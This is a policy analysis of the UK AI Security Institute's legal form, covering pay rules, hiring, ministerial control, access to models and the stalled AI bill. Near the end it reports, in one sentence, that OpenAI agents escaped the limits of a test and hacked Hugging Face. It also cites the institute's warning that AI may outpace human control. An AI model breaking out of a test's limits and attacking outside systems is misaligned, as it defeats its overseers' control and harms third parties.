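This control does not currently limit what AISI pays its researchers, because its top technical salary of £145,000 is £29,000 below the threshold. That salary may have been set to stay below the earlier threshold, which was £150,000 until July 2025, as Markson (2025) reported in *Treasury hikes threshold for when new salaries require senior minister's approval*. Giving a hundred technical staff an extra £29,000 each would cost £2.9 million a year before pensions and tax, or about 4% of AISI's £66 million budget. AISI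 could therefore afford to pay considerably more without changing its legal form, if the government agreed.

The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2026 to 2027* (2026) separately limits the growth in an employer's pay costs to 3.5% this year for staff below the senior civil service. The limit applies to the whole pay bill, so some people can receive more than 3.5% if others receive less. It covers departments, agencies and non-departmental public bodies. New or larger allowances count towards it, which would make a large rise for existing AISI researchers difficult to fit within the limit.

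An employer that wants to exceed the limit must make a business case, normally to the chief secretary, showing that savings will cover the cost in the medium term. Groups of fewer than 500 staff, which would include AISI's researchers, can use a faster route, but it allows less than one percentage point above the limit. Departments can also pay allowances outside the limit to staff on the digital and data pay framework. AISI's technical jobs are not on that framework, so AISI probably cannot use this exemption.

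Senior staff of non-departmental public bodies are outside the 3.5% limit, but the sponsor department must apply the same principles to their annual rises as to those of senior civil servants. The government's *Guidance on the Senior Civil Service pay award 2025/26* limits performance awards for senior civil servants to 3.3% of their total pay bill, so bonuses offer little room to raise pay further.

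Public corporations, such as the National Physical Laboratory, have more freedom to set senior pay. The chief secretary approves pay above £174,000 only for the chief executive, for people whose appointment ministers make or approve, and for anyone who would earn at least as much as the chief executive. For everyone else, the corporation's own remuneration committee assesses the salary. AISI would be unlikely to qualify as a public corporation because it depends on public money.

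The Treasury can also delegate the approval of high salaries to a particular body. It normally limits the number of posts or their total cost, sets an end date and requires regular reports. A body cannot get such a delegation just because it wants to pay more. Since April 2026, according to Government Project Delivery, organisations running projects that seek "Mega Project" status have had their own route to these delegations. AISI could ask the Treasury for similar treatment while remaining a directorate.

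### Leaving for another job

For up to two years after leaving, civil servants must seek approval under the Business Appointment Rules before taking certain outside jobs. The government can impose a waiting period, prohibit lobbying or restrict what the person works on. The rules are relevant to AISI because its testers may learn about the unreleased models of several competing companies, any of which might want to hire them. The rules could also deter candidates who hope to return to an AI company after a year or two in government.

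An ordinary non-departmental public body or company would have to write similar restrictions into its own contracts and code of conduct. It would have good reason to do so, because conflicts of interest also arise outside the civil service. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports one at ARIA, the independent research funder.

The Treasury also oversees special severance payments, which exceed what an employer owes a departing employee. Civil Service World's *Treasury further eases controls on special severance payments* reports that accounting officers can now approve these payments themselves unless the payment is novel, contentious or likely to set a precedent.

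### One engineer, four employers

Suppose an American research engineer wants to leave a frontier AI company in London for a state institute. She has lived in Britain for a year on an employer-sponsored visa and earns £250,000. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer, AISI* advert of April 2026 covered several levels of seniority, with level 4 starting at £85,000. She is experienced enough for £135,000, the top of level 6, but might ask for £180,000. The table shows how the institute's legal form would affect her appointment.

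| | Directorate | Executive agency | Ordinary non-departmental public body | Government-owned company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves £135,000 | The department, within AISI's pay levels | The agency, within the pay structure its department allows | The body, within its own pay scales | The company |
| Who approves £180,000 | Chief secretary to the Treasury | Chief secretary | Chief secretary, after the sponsor minister and permanent secretary | Chief secretary if the company counts as central government; otherwise usually the company |
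| How the employer fills the post | Open competition, or an exception for a fixed period | Open competition, or an exception for a fixed period | Its own procedure | Its own procedure |
| Whether she is eligible | Only if the post is exempt from the usual nationality rules | Only if the post is exempt from the usual nationality rules | Yes, if the body can sponsor her visa | Yes, if the company can sponsor her visa |
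| What happens when she leaves | Business Appointment Rules | Business Appointment Rules | Terms of her contract and the body's code | Terms of her contract and the company's code |

At £135,000, the candidate would earn almost 50% less than at any of the four employers. The offer would not need a Treasury minister's approval, so the institute could make it as soon as it had chosen her. In a directorate on AISI's current terms, she would receive a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £60,395, plus a pension contribution of about £21,600.

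If a candidate held out for £180,000, a civil service directorate would need its accounting officer's approval before sending the case through the Cabinet Office's pay team to the Chief Secretary to the Treasury. The Treasury tells departments to allow at least three weeks after submission, which is three times as long as the whole hiring process normally takes in the candidate's field. An ordinary non-departmental public body would face the same wait, although it would be exempt from the rules on open competition. An institute set up as a company could approve the salary itself only if it was a public corporation and its chief executive earned more than £180,000.

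The executive agency would change very little for her, since it would work under the same rules on appointment, nationality and jobs after leaving. Its chief executive would approve requests that the department's permanent secretary approves now. The agency might even have less freedom over pay than AISI does if its department tied it to the departmental pay structure, as the UK Space Agency's department did.

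In all four cases, she would probably have to wait another year for Security Clearance, because she has lived in Britain for only one year. Until then, the institute could give her only work that needed no higher clearance. A Crown body like the Health and Safety Executive would have the same rules as a directorate on competitive recruitment, nationality and jobs after leaving.

Seconding an expert from a frontier AI company might solve the problem of pay. Her company would continue to employ her, and the institute would reimburse part of her salary. In the Treasury's example, a public body reimburses £100,000 of a secondee's £250,000 salary and doesn't need the chief secretary's approval, because only the public contribution counts towards the threshold. This is the cheapest way for the government to borrow such an expert, but it is poorly suited to an institute that tests frontier companies'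 models. AISI could hardly let her test her own employer's models, or show her a competitor's unreleased one.

### Why researchers join and leave

Pay is only part of what attracts researchers to AISI. Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the institute, where he became chief scientist. He argued in *Why I joined AISI* that coordination was important and lacked resources. Two years later, in *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026), he called the job his favourite to date. In his first few days, he had helped correct the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made at an international summit in 2024. Few jobs at an AI company would have let him influence government policy so quickly.

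AISI also offers its researchers unreleased models to study, freedom to publish, and research without pressure to build a product. The AI Security Institute's *About* page also lists priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. A public body outside the civil service could offer much of this if companies kept sharing their models with it. It would find it harder to stay close to ministers, since that closeness comes partly from working in the same department as the officials who advise them.

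Access to models is a limited attraction for researchers. Irving wrote that some research is easiest inside an AI company, particularly work that needs full access to the internal workings of the most capable models. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged there. He later decided he had underestimated how much independent researchers could do, because safety teams at AI companies tend to pursue a narrow range of strategies.

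The post *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work* quotes an early argument for an employer outside the civil service. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wanted a state AI laboratory led by a technical expert, with freedoms modelled on those of ARIA, which has unusual latitude over pay. The institute warned that "a business-as-usual public lab will fail". AISI's growth inside a department counts against the idea that only an ARIA-like body could recruit technical experts. But AISI has not been run as an ordinary civil service unit, because it obtained special hiring approvals and large pay supplements. The warning may have been right about the usual rules but too pessimistic about how far the government would relax them.

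Irving thought that friction with government had declined in many ways. He wrote that good results tend to persuade people to grant more freedom. He was staying on as an adviser and encouraging others to apply for his job, so he had an incentive to be positive.

It is harder to tell how well AISI keeps its staff, because it does not appear to publish a turnover rate. In his October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, still spoke of "over a hundred exceptional technical experts", but the total could be that high even if many had left and been replaced.

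Some of the known departures were senior. By November 2026 AISI listed Irving and Yarin Gal, a research director, as former leaders. In October its job board had eight listings, one inviting expressions of interest in becoming a research director. Irving left for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, so he would probably have left London even if the institute had had a different legal form.

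Other researchers left to pursue a different approach. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that members of AISI's alignment team, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, had joined the research group Timaeus to form a nonprofit. Its founders wrote in *Resolution (fka Sequent)* that the experimental programmes at AI companies were unlikely to provide enough confidence before anyone trained a superintelligent system. They wanted to back several more theoretical approaches at once and automate much of the research. They chose a nonprofit over an AI company, which suggests that control over the research mattered to them as well as pay. A public body with its own research agenda might have kept some of them, though AISI already had a team working on the same problem.

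Perhaps the clearest advantage a non-departmental public body would have in keeping staff is that it could offer them permanent jobs from the start, even at the same salary as AISI. Someone who joins AISI by exception normally does so for a fixed period, and then has to win an open competition to stay permanently.

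## Control over leadership, money, research and publication

A public research institute's independence depends mainly on who can appoint and remove its head, set its budget, choose its research and publish the results. At AISI, ministers and senior officials have final authority over all four decisions. They have mostly let its scientists decide what to test, but they have also renamed the institute, added to its work and moved it to another department without needing Parliament's consent.

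### Who appoints the head

AISI's director is a civil servant. The rules on merit and open competition limit whom the government can appoint permanently, but they don't guarantee the director a fixed term. The department can move the director to another job, as it can any other senior official.

AISI had three directors in little more than a year. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, left in August 2025 to become DSIT's interim director general for AI. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director that autumn. AISI confirmed the appointment only after a journalist asked about it, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. MLex, in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw the appointment as a step towards security and defence and away from safety. Beaumont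 returned to GCHQ in August 2026. Henry de Zoete became director and Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). None of these changes appears to have followed a dispute over AISI's findings.

De Zoete had been a special adviser to the Conservative minister Michael Gove, digital director of the Vote Leave campaign and AI adviser to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. The Labour government hired him in March 2026 as a part-time adviser on AI and investment (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). DSIT said that this appointment complied with civil service rules, but did not say whether it had advertised the post. The Labour government evidently did not reserve senior AI jobs for its own supporters. But within months de Zoete went from attracting investment in AI to running the institute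 that tests AI companies' products, and a separate board might have questioned that move more closely.

Several people have worked for AISI and for ministers at the same time. Jade Leung was AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser from August 2025 until the end of September 2026. When the Cabinet Office announced that she would become vice-chair, it also made her security adviser to the AI Taskforce, the prime minister's new policy team. Ilott's job as director general covered both AISI and "AI opportunities", according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* page, so one official oversaw both the testing and the promotion of AI. He now runs the AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

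In an ordinary non-departmental public body, a minister who wanted to replace the head would normally have to work through the board.

### Who sets the budget

AISI is funded from its department's budget, which ministers agree with the Treasury. The government gave AISI's predecessor, the taskforce, an initial £100 million in 2023. When DSIT founded the institute, it promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024-25 funding each year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. By September 2024, outside researchers had put the total commitment at £400 million. AISI's current £66 million a year is consistent with that figure if the money covers six years.

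Ministers added to this in the October 2026 Budget. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. AISI's share was an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is nearly two years of AISI's current budget. The effect on its annual spending depends on how many years the money must last. Over three years, it would add £40 million a year, or about 60%.

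The increase suggests that being inside government has not left AISI short of money. It may even have helped, since the ministers who decided on the increase already knew the institute's work. But they could also reverse it. The next review of departmental spending is due in 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), and AISI cannot negotiate with the Treasury for itself.

Ministers also decide which other bodies work on the same risks. In the same package they put £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab up to £200 million in credits to use their models. AISI tests models from both companies, so the government it belongs to now has a financial reason to stay on good terms with them.

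A legally separate institute would still depend on ministers for money, because a sponsor department would pay its grant each year and could cut it. But the institute would have its own accounts, so outsiders could see a cut more easily than one inside a department's budget.

### Who chooses the research

Ministers decide AISI's remit, and within it AISI's own staff make most decisions about research. Nate Burnikell set research strategy and led the technical teams as deputy director of the research unit before he became chief strategy officer, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell* page. Another official, Brigit Goebelbecker, had a central role in developing AISI's priorities alongside its executives, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*.

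The clearest example is the institute's change of name, which Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. In his letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had "instructed" AISI to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. He had also launched a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office on problems such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

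The government argued that this changed less than it seemed to. In *AI Security Institute*, his statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said that the name better reflected priorities the team had always had. Other DSIT programmes already dealt with bias and discrimination. He also said the institute would still study the risk that AI models might become dangerous without anyone misusing them.

Critics worried about the security label's effect on the quality of testing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, welcomed signs that AISI might investigate the use of advanced AI in defence. But she warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear these systems before they were ready. She wanted the evaluations insulated from partnerships with industry, whereas Kyle told Parliament that AISI's work was rooted in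 them.

AISI's later work supports part of the government's defence. In November 2026 its directors warned the prime minister about losing control of AI, a classic AI safety concern, so the new name had not confined the institute to crime and terrorism. Khlaaf's objection is harder to settle, because outsiders would need to see the evaluations in detail to judge how thorough they were.

The episode also showed how much control ministers have over the institute. Kyle did not have to consult a board, amend a framework document or win a vote to give it more to do. Unless AISI gains a statutory footing, a successor could use the same power to end its research on a subject that embarrassed the government.

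Ministers can also reorganise the department around the institute. Two trade bodies, techUK and the Startup Coalition, warned that splitting up DSIT's work, including AISI's, could slow momentum and investment, according to pharmaphorum's *New UK PM shuts down science and tech department*. The government went ahead in July 2026. Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the changes scattered responsibility for technology policy across government. The Institute for Government, a think tank, saw little reason to dismantle DSIT and noted that such changes can cost hundreds of millions of pounds. Three months after the change, the AI Security Institute still described itself online as a directorate of the abolished department. A statutory body would also have had to work with a new sponsor, but it would have kept its legal identity and management.

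### Who publishes the results

AISI publishes a good deal of research, including comparisons of named companies' models. It has no legal right to publish against its department's wishes. Secrecy and its agreements with AI companies further limit what it can publish.

The most important publication so far is probably the letter that AISI's directors sent to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham read two passages aloud to a committee of MPs the next day (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee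 and control them. They also told him that current safety methods had significant limitations and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

Burnham told the MPs that he would make the letter public that afternoon. His office then published all four pages under the name of the AI Security Institute (2026). A government that wanted to hide bad news about AI would probably not have published it.

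But the letter also suited Burnham's plans. He had said in September that AI would be at the top of Britain's agenda when it took over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and he used the letter to introduce four principles for an international discussion. He told the MPs that he had taken considerable advice before speaking. The letter had arrived only the day before, so officials may have prepared it with the hearing in mind. Burnham could also have chosen not to publish it. The episode therefore reveals little about what would happen if AISI reached a conclusion that the prime minister disliked, such as that a company he was courting had released a dangerous model.

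One remedy would be to require the institute to publish its main findings within a fixed time, with exceptions for national security and trade secrets. The department could adopt this rule immediately as policy, and an Act could make it binding on later ministers.

### The case for staying close to ministers

An institute can be fully independent and have no influence. Supporters of the present arrangement can argue that governments act on findings when the people who produce them already have access to decision-makers. AISI grew out of direct contact with a prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street in 2023. He recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

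AISI's test results have since led to action within days. In April 2026 it found that Anthropic's Mythos model was substantially better at cyber attacks than any model it had tested before. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) linked that finding to a letter from the technology secretary and the security minister. In the letter, *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do work that had previously required rare expertise. An outside body could have published the same result, but ministers might have taken longer to respond to it.

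The November letter became government policy even faster. Burnham's four principles were human control at every level, transparency from developers, independent verification of how developers manage risks, and the use of AI for good. By then he had several other reasons to act, including that more AI-assisted cyber attacks had reached the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, and that people at the AI companies had told him intervention was needed. It is hard to say how much AISI's warning influenced him, though he thought it important enough to quote at length.

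AISI's closeness to government has also given it a more senior advocate. Kanishka Narayan, whose earlier, more junior post covered AISI, became the first AI minister at cabinet level in July 2026, according to Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026).

All these examples are limited as evidence because the government wanted to do roughly what AISI's findings implied, such as warning businesses or leading an international debate. Nobody outside government can count the findings that ministers received and ignored. Closeness to government may well help good advice reach ministers quickly, but it also lets them choose which advice goes any further.

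Some of the benefit might survive a change of legal form. Ministers could give a separate institute the right to brief the prime minister directly and keep some of its staff on secondment in the Cabinet Office. The UK Space Agency's framework document, by contrast, routed most of the agency's advice through a policy team.

### Three tests for a separate body

The Cabinet Office applies three tests when a department wants to create an arm's-length body, and meeting one is enough to make a case. The body should perform a technical function that needs outside expertise, a function that requires political impartiality, or a function that requires someone independent of ministers to establish facts.

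AISI easily passes the technical test, because few officials elsewhere in government could measure whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon. But AISI recruited its experts while it was a directorate, so this test gives little reason to move it.

Impartiality is less clear-cut. AISI's permanent staff are civil servants, so they must already be politically impartial, and its evaluations seldom favour one party over another. The more realistic danger is that ministers would favour a company. The government wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and two of them are now supporting one of its laboratories. Ministers therefore have an interest in the test results, and the public might doubt a favourable result even if nobody had interfered. But some of AISI's work, such as research on crime with the Home Office, is meant to serve the government's priorities and does not need to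 be independent of them.

The third test gives AISI its strongest case for independence. Whether a model's safeguards can withstand a determined attacker is a question of fact, and the answer should not depend on who is in office. The same reasoning has long supported the independence of official statistics. It applies more strongly to AISI's evaluations and basic research than to its advice to ministers on how to respond to them. A government could therefore move the testers to an independent body and keep the advisers in the department, but this would risk recreating the division between the UK Space Agency and its department.

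### The Tony Blair Institute's proposal

The fullest argument for moving AISI out of its department is in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, published in September 2024. The new Labour government was then drafting an AI bill, and media reports suggested that it would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. Six researchers, including academics at Oxford and a former adviser to the technology secretary, wrote the joint position paper. They consulted people from universities, charities and companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, though contributors did not necessarily endorse every point.

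The researchers wanted Parliament to pass a law making AISI an independent technical body "with operational freedom and limited political control". Its main tasks would be to advance the science of evaluating and monitoring advanced AI, promote international standards for safety testing, and support independent assessments of AI systems and developers' safety practices. The researchers did not want AISI to become a regulator. It could test models itself where this advanced its research, but companies would remain responsible for showing that their products were safe.

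Their main reason for independence was trust. They compared AISI with the National Physical Laboratory and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which companies respect for technical expertise, and thought that freedom from political control would help AISI keep a productive relationship with industry. Companies had their own interest in this, since they would rather deal with a scientific body than an enforcer. The fear that ministers might suppress a finding is a separate concern. Both concerns support the same legal form but might lead to different rules. A company worried about trade secrets would want tight limits on what AISI could publish, while a citizen worried about political interference would want AISI to have a duty to publish.

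The researchers tried to satisfy both. They proposed giving AISI a mandate to share information with regulators and the public for clearly defined purposes, while respecting trade secrets. They also wanted it to be more open about its funding and suggested exploring contributions from industry. They cautioned against defining its role solely in terms of national security. Five months later, Kyle gave it a name that largely defined it that way. The researchers also urged the government not to repeat its experience with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which never gained its planned independence.

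They offered the National Data Guardian as a possible model. This official advises on how the health and care system in England uses patients' confidential information. The post began in 2014 with no basis in law, and Parliament made it statutory in 2018. The guardian can publish guidance, which public bodies in health and social care must take into account, but cannot punish anyone who ignores it. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law.

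The National Data Guardian has a legal right to publish advice that others must consider, which is a useful precedent for AISI. A similar clause could require ministers to respond to AISI's warnings. The comparison is otherwise weak because the guardian is one person with a small office, appointed by the health secretary, and does not need a laboratory, secret intelligence or the cooperation of foreign companies. The 2024 proposal left open who would appoint AISI's head and how its budget would be protected from a hostile minister. Those details would determine how limited political control was. By the end of November 2026 the government had not given AISI statutory independence.

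### What ARIA's founding Act protects

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022, which created the research funder ARIA, is a more detailed model. Ministers intended the Act to give ARIA more freedom than other public funders have.

The Act makes ARIA a separate legal body outside the Crown. The Secretary of State appoints the chair and the other non-executive members, and chose the first chief executive, but ARIA appoints later ones. The government's chief scientific adviser has a seat on the board. Ministers' choice of chair can still cause disputes, such as the one in 2026 over Matt Clifford's role at Anthropic. ARIA employs its own staff and sets their terms, while the Secretary of State decides what non-executive members are paid.

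ARIA must give the Secretary of State information about its work on request. It does not have to answer public requests under the Freedom of Information Act, because Parliament left it outside that law. Its independence from ministers therefore came with less openness to the public, which would suit an AI safety institute badly because its main product is information.

Unlike the UK Space Agency, ARIA has unusually strong protection against closure. Ministers can dissolve it by regulations that both Houses of Parliament approve, but not until February 2032, ten years after the Act became law. Before then, a government would need a new Act to abolish it.

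| Power | AISI | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the head | The department, under civil service rules | ARIA, with a chair whom the minister appoints |
| Setting the budget | Ministers, as part of the department's budget | Ministers, through grants |
| Choosing the research | AISI's staff, within a remit that ministers can change | ARIA, unless ministers issue directions on national security |
| Publishing results | AISI's staff, unless the department objects | ARIA, though the Act does not guarantee publication |
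| Closing the body | Ministers, at any time | Parliament, or ministers with its approval from 2032 |

The Act that set up ARIA lets ministers give it directions in the interests of national security. ARIA funds speculative science, so ministers should rarely have grounds to use this power. But AISI studies cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons and the loss of control over AI, so a minister could present almost any instruction to it as a matter of national security. A government that copied the Act for an AI institute would need to narrow this power, perhaps by letting ministers restrict the release of secret details but not change the institute's conclusions.

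The Act doesn't secure ARIA's income either. It lets the Secretary of State make grants but doesn't fix their size, so even a minister without the power to close ARIA could shrink it by cutting its grants.

### Whether legal independence changes behaviour

Political scientists have compared public bodies' formal independence with their independence in practice, mostly by studying regulators. In *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies*, Fabrizio Gilardi (2002) built an index of formal independence based on rules on matters such as how long an agency's head serves, who can dismiss the head, where the agency's money comes from and whether the government can overturn its decisions. He found that European governments gave more formal independence to regulators of markets such as telecommunications, where investors needed confidence that the rules would last, than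 to regulators in areas such as food safety.

AISI would score close to the bottom of an index of legal independence. Its head has no fixed term, its budget is part of a department's, and no law mentions its independence. In practice, it has been more independent than its legal position suggests. Its staff largely run their own research programme and have told a prime minister that AI may outpace human control.

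In *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007), Martino Maggetti compared regulators in several West European countries and found similar mismatches. He treated independence in practice as freedom from both politicians and the companies an agency oversees. Formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Other conditions mattered, including an agency's age and its membership of a network of foreign counterparts. AISI is young, but it has close links with institutes abroad, which may give its scientists a professional standard to defend if a minister pressures them.

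Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop (2013), in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?*, found that agencies with stronger legal protection tended to be more independent of politicians in practice. This is compatible with Maggetti's result, since legal protection can make independence more likely without guaranteeing it. Neither study covered research institutes that test products without any power over the companies that make them, so both are only a rough guide to AISI.

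Maggetti's second kind of independence, from companies, deserves as much attention as the first. A new Act could stop a minister from rewriting AISI's conclusions, but its scientists would still have a reason to soften them if AISI relied on companies' goodwill for access to unreleased models.

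## Access to models and the question of legal powers

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. British law does not oblige a company to hand over a model, wait for the results or act on them. This voluntary testing dates from the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where developers agreed to let the institute examine their models before release. Access was uneven at first. In 2024 Computer Weekly reported that MPs on the Commons science committee were concerned about reports that the institute could not get access to some of these models.

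Access later improved. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which records a House of Lords exchange on 16 June, a minister told peers that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations to examine Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release. (Fable is Mythos with added safeguards.)

### Why companies cooperate

The minister's explanation was that developers respect AISI. This is plausible to a degree, because the institute gives them expert testing that they would otherwise have to do themselves or buy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release evaluations, when developers still have time to fix them.

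AISI also has access to classified knowledge, which a company may need to judge whether its model would help someone build a weapon. And the government can act on what the testers find. After AISI tested Mythos, it worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise British companies and regulators on how to defend themselves. A developer about to release a model with strong hacking skills has good reason to want potential victims warned.

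Finally, ministers could ask Parliament to make testing compulsory, so companies that want to avoid a law have an incentive to show that the voluntary system works.

Most of this would survive a move out of the department, though some of it would need new arrangements. The technical reputation belongs largely to the staff and would go with them. The new body could also keep its classified knowledge if it had cleared staff, secure premises and an agreement with the intelligence agencies on what it could see. A Crown body might find that agreement easier to reach than a company or a university would. Only ministers and Parliament can carry out the threat of legislation, so it would be as credible after the move as before. A separate institute would most obviously lack a minister's ability to raise a problem with another government, which matters because the problem in the autumn of 2026 was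 of that kind.

### The White House request

Some months earlier, American officials had begun to control who could use the most advanced models. In the June debate, one peer said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make Mythos and Fable unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen. Another said that the US government had acted under existing legislation because of security flaws. The minister confirmed that the models were by then unavailable worldwide, including in the United States. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) says that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

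In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. The company said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners in the US and abroad. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the report the next day. Both companies declined to comment. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the fullest account.

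A senior American official explained to Politico that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared a model with partners, and that it could ask this of the developers "because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 a few months before, unless American agencies had seen those models first.

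*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to three models that the companies had launched on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

The administration changed its mind on or shortly before 11 October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on a report in the Telegraph, said that American developers could again give AISI early access without going against the administration. The next day the Cabinet Office announced that AISI's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

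Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was longer for Anthropic's models, because the company was already withholding Mythos 5.1 when Politico published its story.

The damage also varied by model. Once Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models were on sale, AISI could study them as any customer could, although it had lost the chance to find problems before the public did. It could not do this with Mythos 5.1, because nobody in Britain could buy it. The restriction therefore did the most harm with the model that the developer and the US government considered most sensitive, which is also the one a British government would most want to assess for itself.

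### Whether another legal form would have helped

The White House would very probably have made the same request if AISI had been a non-departmental public body instead of a directorate, since either would have been foreign. It addressed the request to the developers and gave as its reasons their nationality and the security of American systems. It did not mention AISI's place in the British state.

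The June restriction, as peers described it, covered foreigners in general, and an administration prepared to cut off private customers abroad seems unlikely to exempt a foreign laboratory because of who appoints its board. Even so, Washington might have had less reason to worry about AISI if it were more clearly a scientific evaluator and less clearly an arm of a foreign government. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, distinguishes access by governments from access by independent evaluators, who test models to provide assurance about their safety and security. AISI is a bit of both.

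A separate body might even have waited longer. British ministers and officials could raise the matter directly with Washington on behalf of a unit in the department that supports the prime minister. An independent institute would have had to ask its sponsor department to do this. The sponsor would presumably have agreed, but it would have had other matters to discuss with the Americans too. The public accounts don't explain why the administration reversed its decision, so it is unclear how much British lobbying contributed.

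Legal powers would have made more difference than legal form, but still a limited one. A law forbidding companies to sell a frontier model in Britain until AISI had tested it would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which was not on sale there. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic would have had to either refuse its own government's request or delay the British launch. It would most likely have delayed, and British customers would have had to wait until the two governments settled the matter. The delay might have put as much pressure on the British government as on the US government.

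### The bill that did not arrive

The governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026). The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, included a similar commitment. By September 2024 officials were drafting a bill that was expected to cover both the companies' commitments and AISI's legal form.

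These proposals can be adopted separately, though the debate has often treated them as one. An Act could make AISI independent without giving it powers over companies, as ARIA's founding Act did for a research funder. It could also give a minister the power to demand access to models and leave AISI as a directorate that carries out the tests.

According to the campaign group ControlAI, Peter Kyle said as technology secretary that Labour would make the commitments mandatory, and the government, in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan (a set of proposals for expanding the use of AI in Britain), promised to put AISI on a statutory basis. But no bill followed. When a peer asked in June 2026 whether the government would give AISI a statutory power to delay or prevent dangerous launches, the minister replied that existing sector regulators were best placed to deal with AI risks.

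Parliament has given ministers one relevant power in the meantime. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows them to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content. Rough reported in October that they had not used this power.

The pressure to legislate increased after July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a letter dated 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), science committee chair Chi Onwurah asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, wanted a new AI safety law and an oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the entire supply chain. According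 to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, more than 70 MPs and peers went further and asked the prime minister to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, but the government told them this was not the right approach.

The government was at first "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", Narayan (2026) wrote on 23 September in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee. Politico broke the news of the White House request the next day. In his speech on 12 October, Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

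The legislation he had in mind was fairly narrow and would not give AISI a right to see a model. The Cabinet Office said it would look at using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to protect essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, from AI systems that evade human control. It would also consider how organisations should report serious incidents and near misses.

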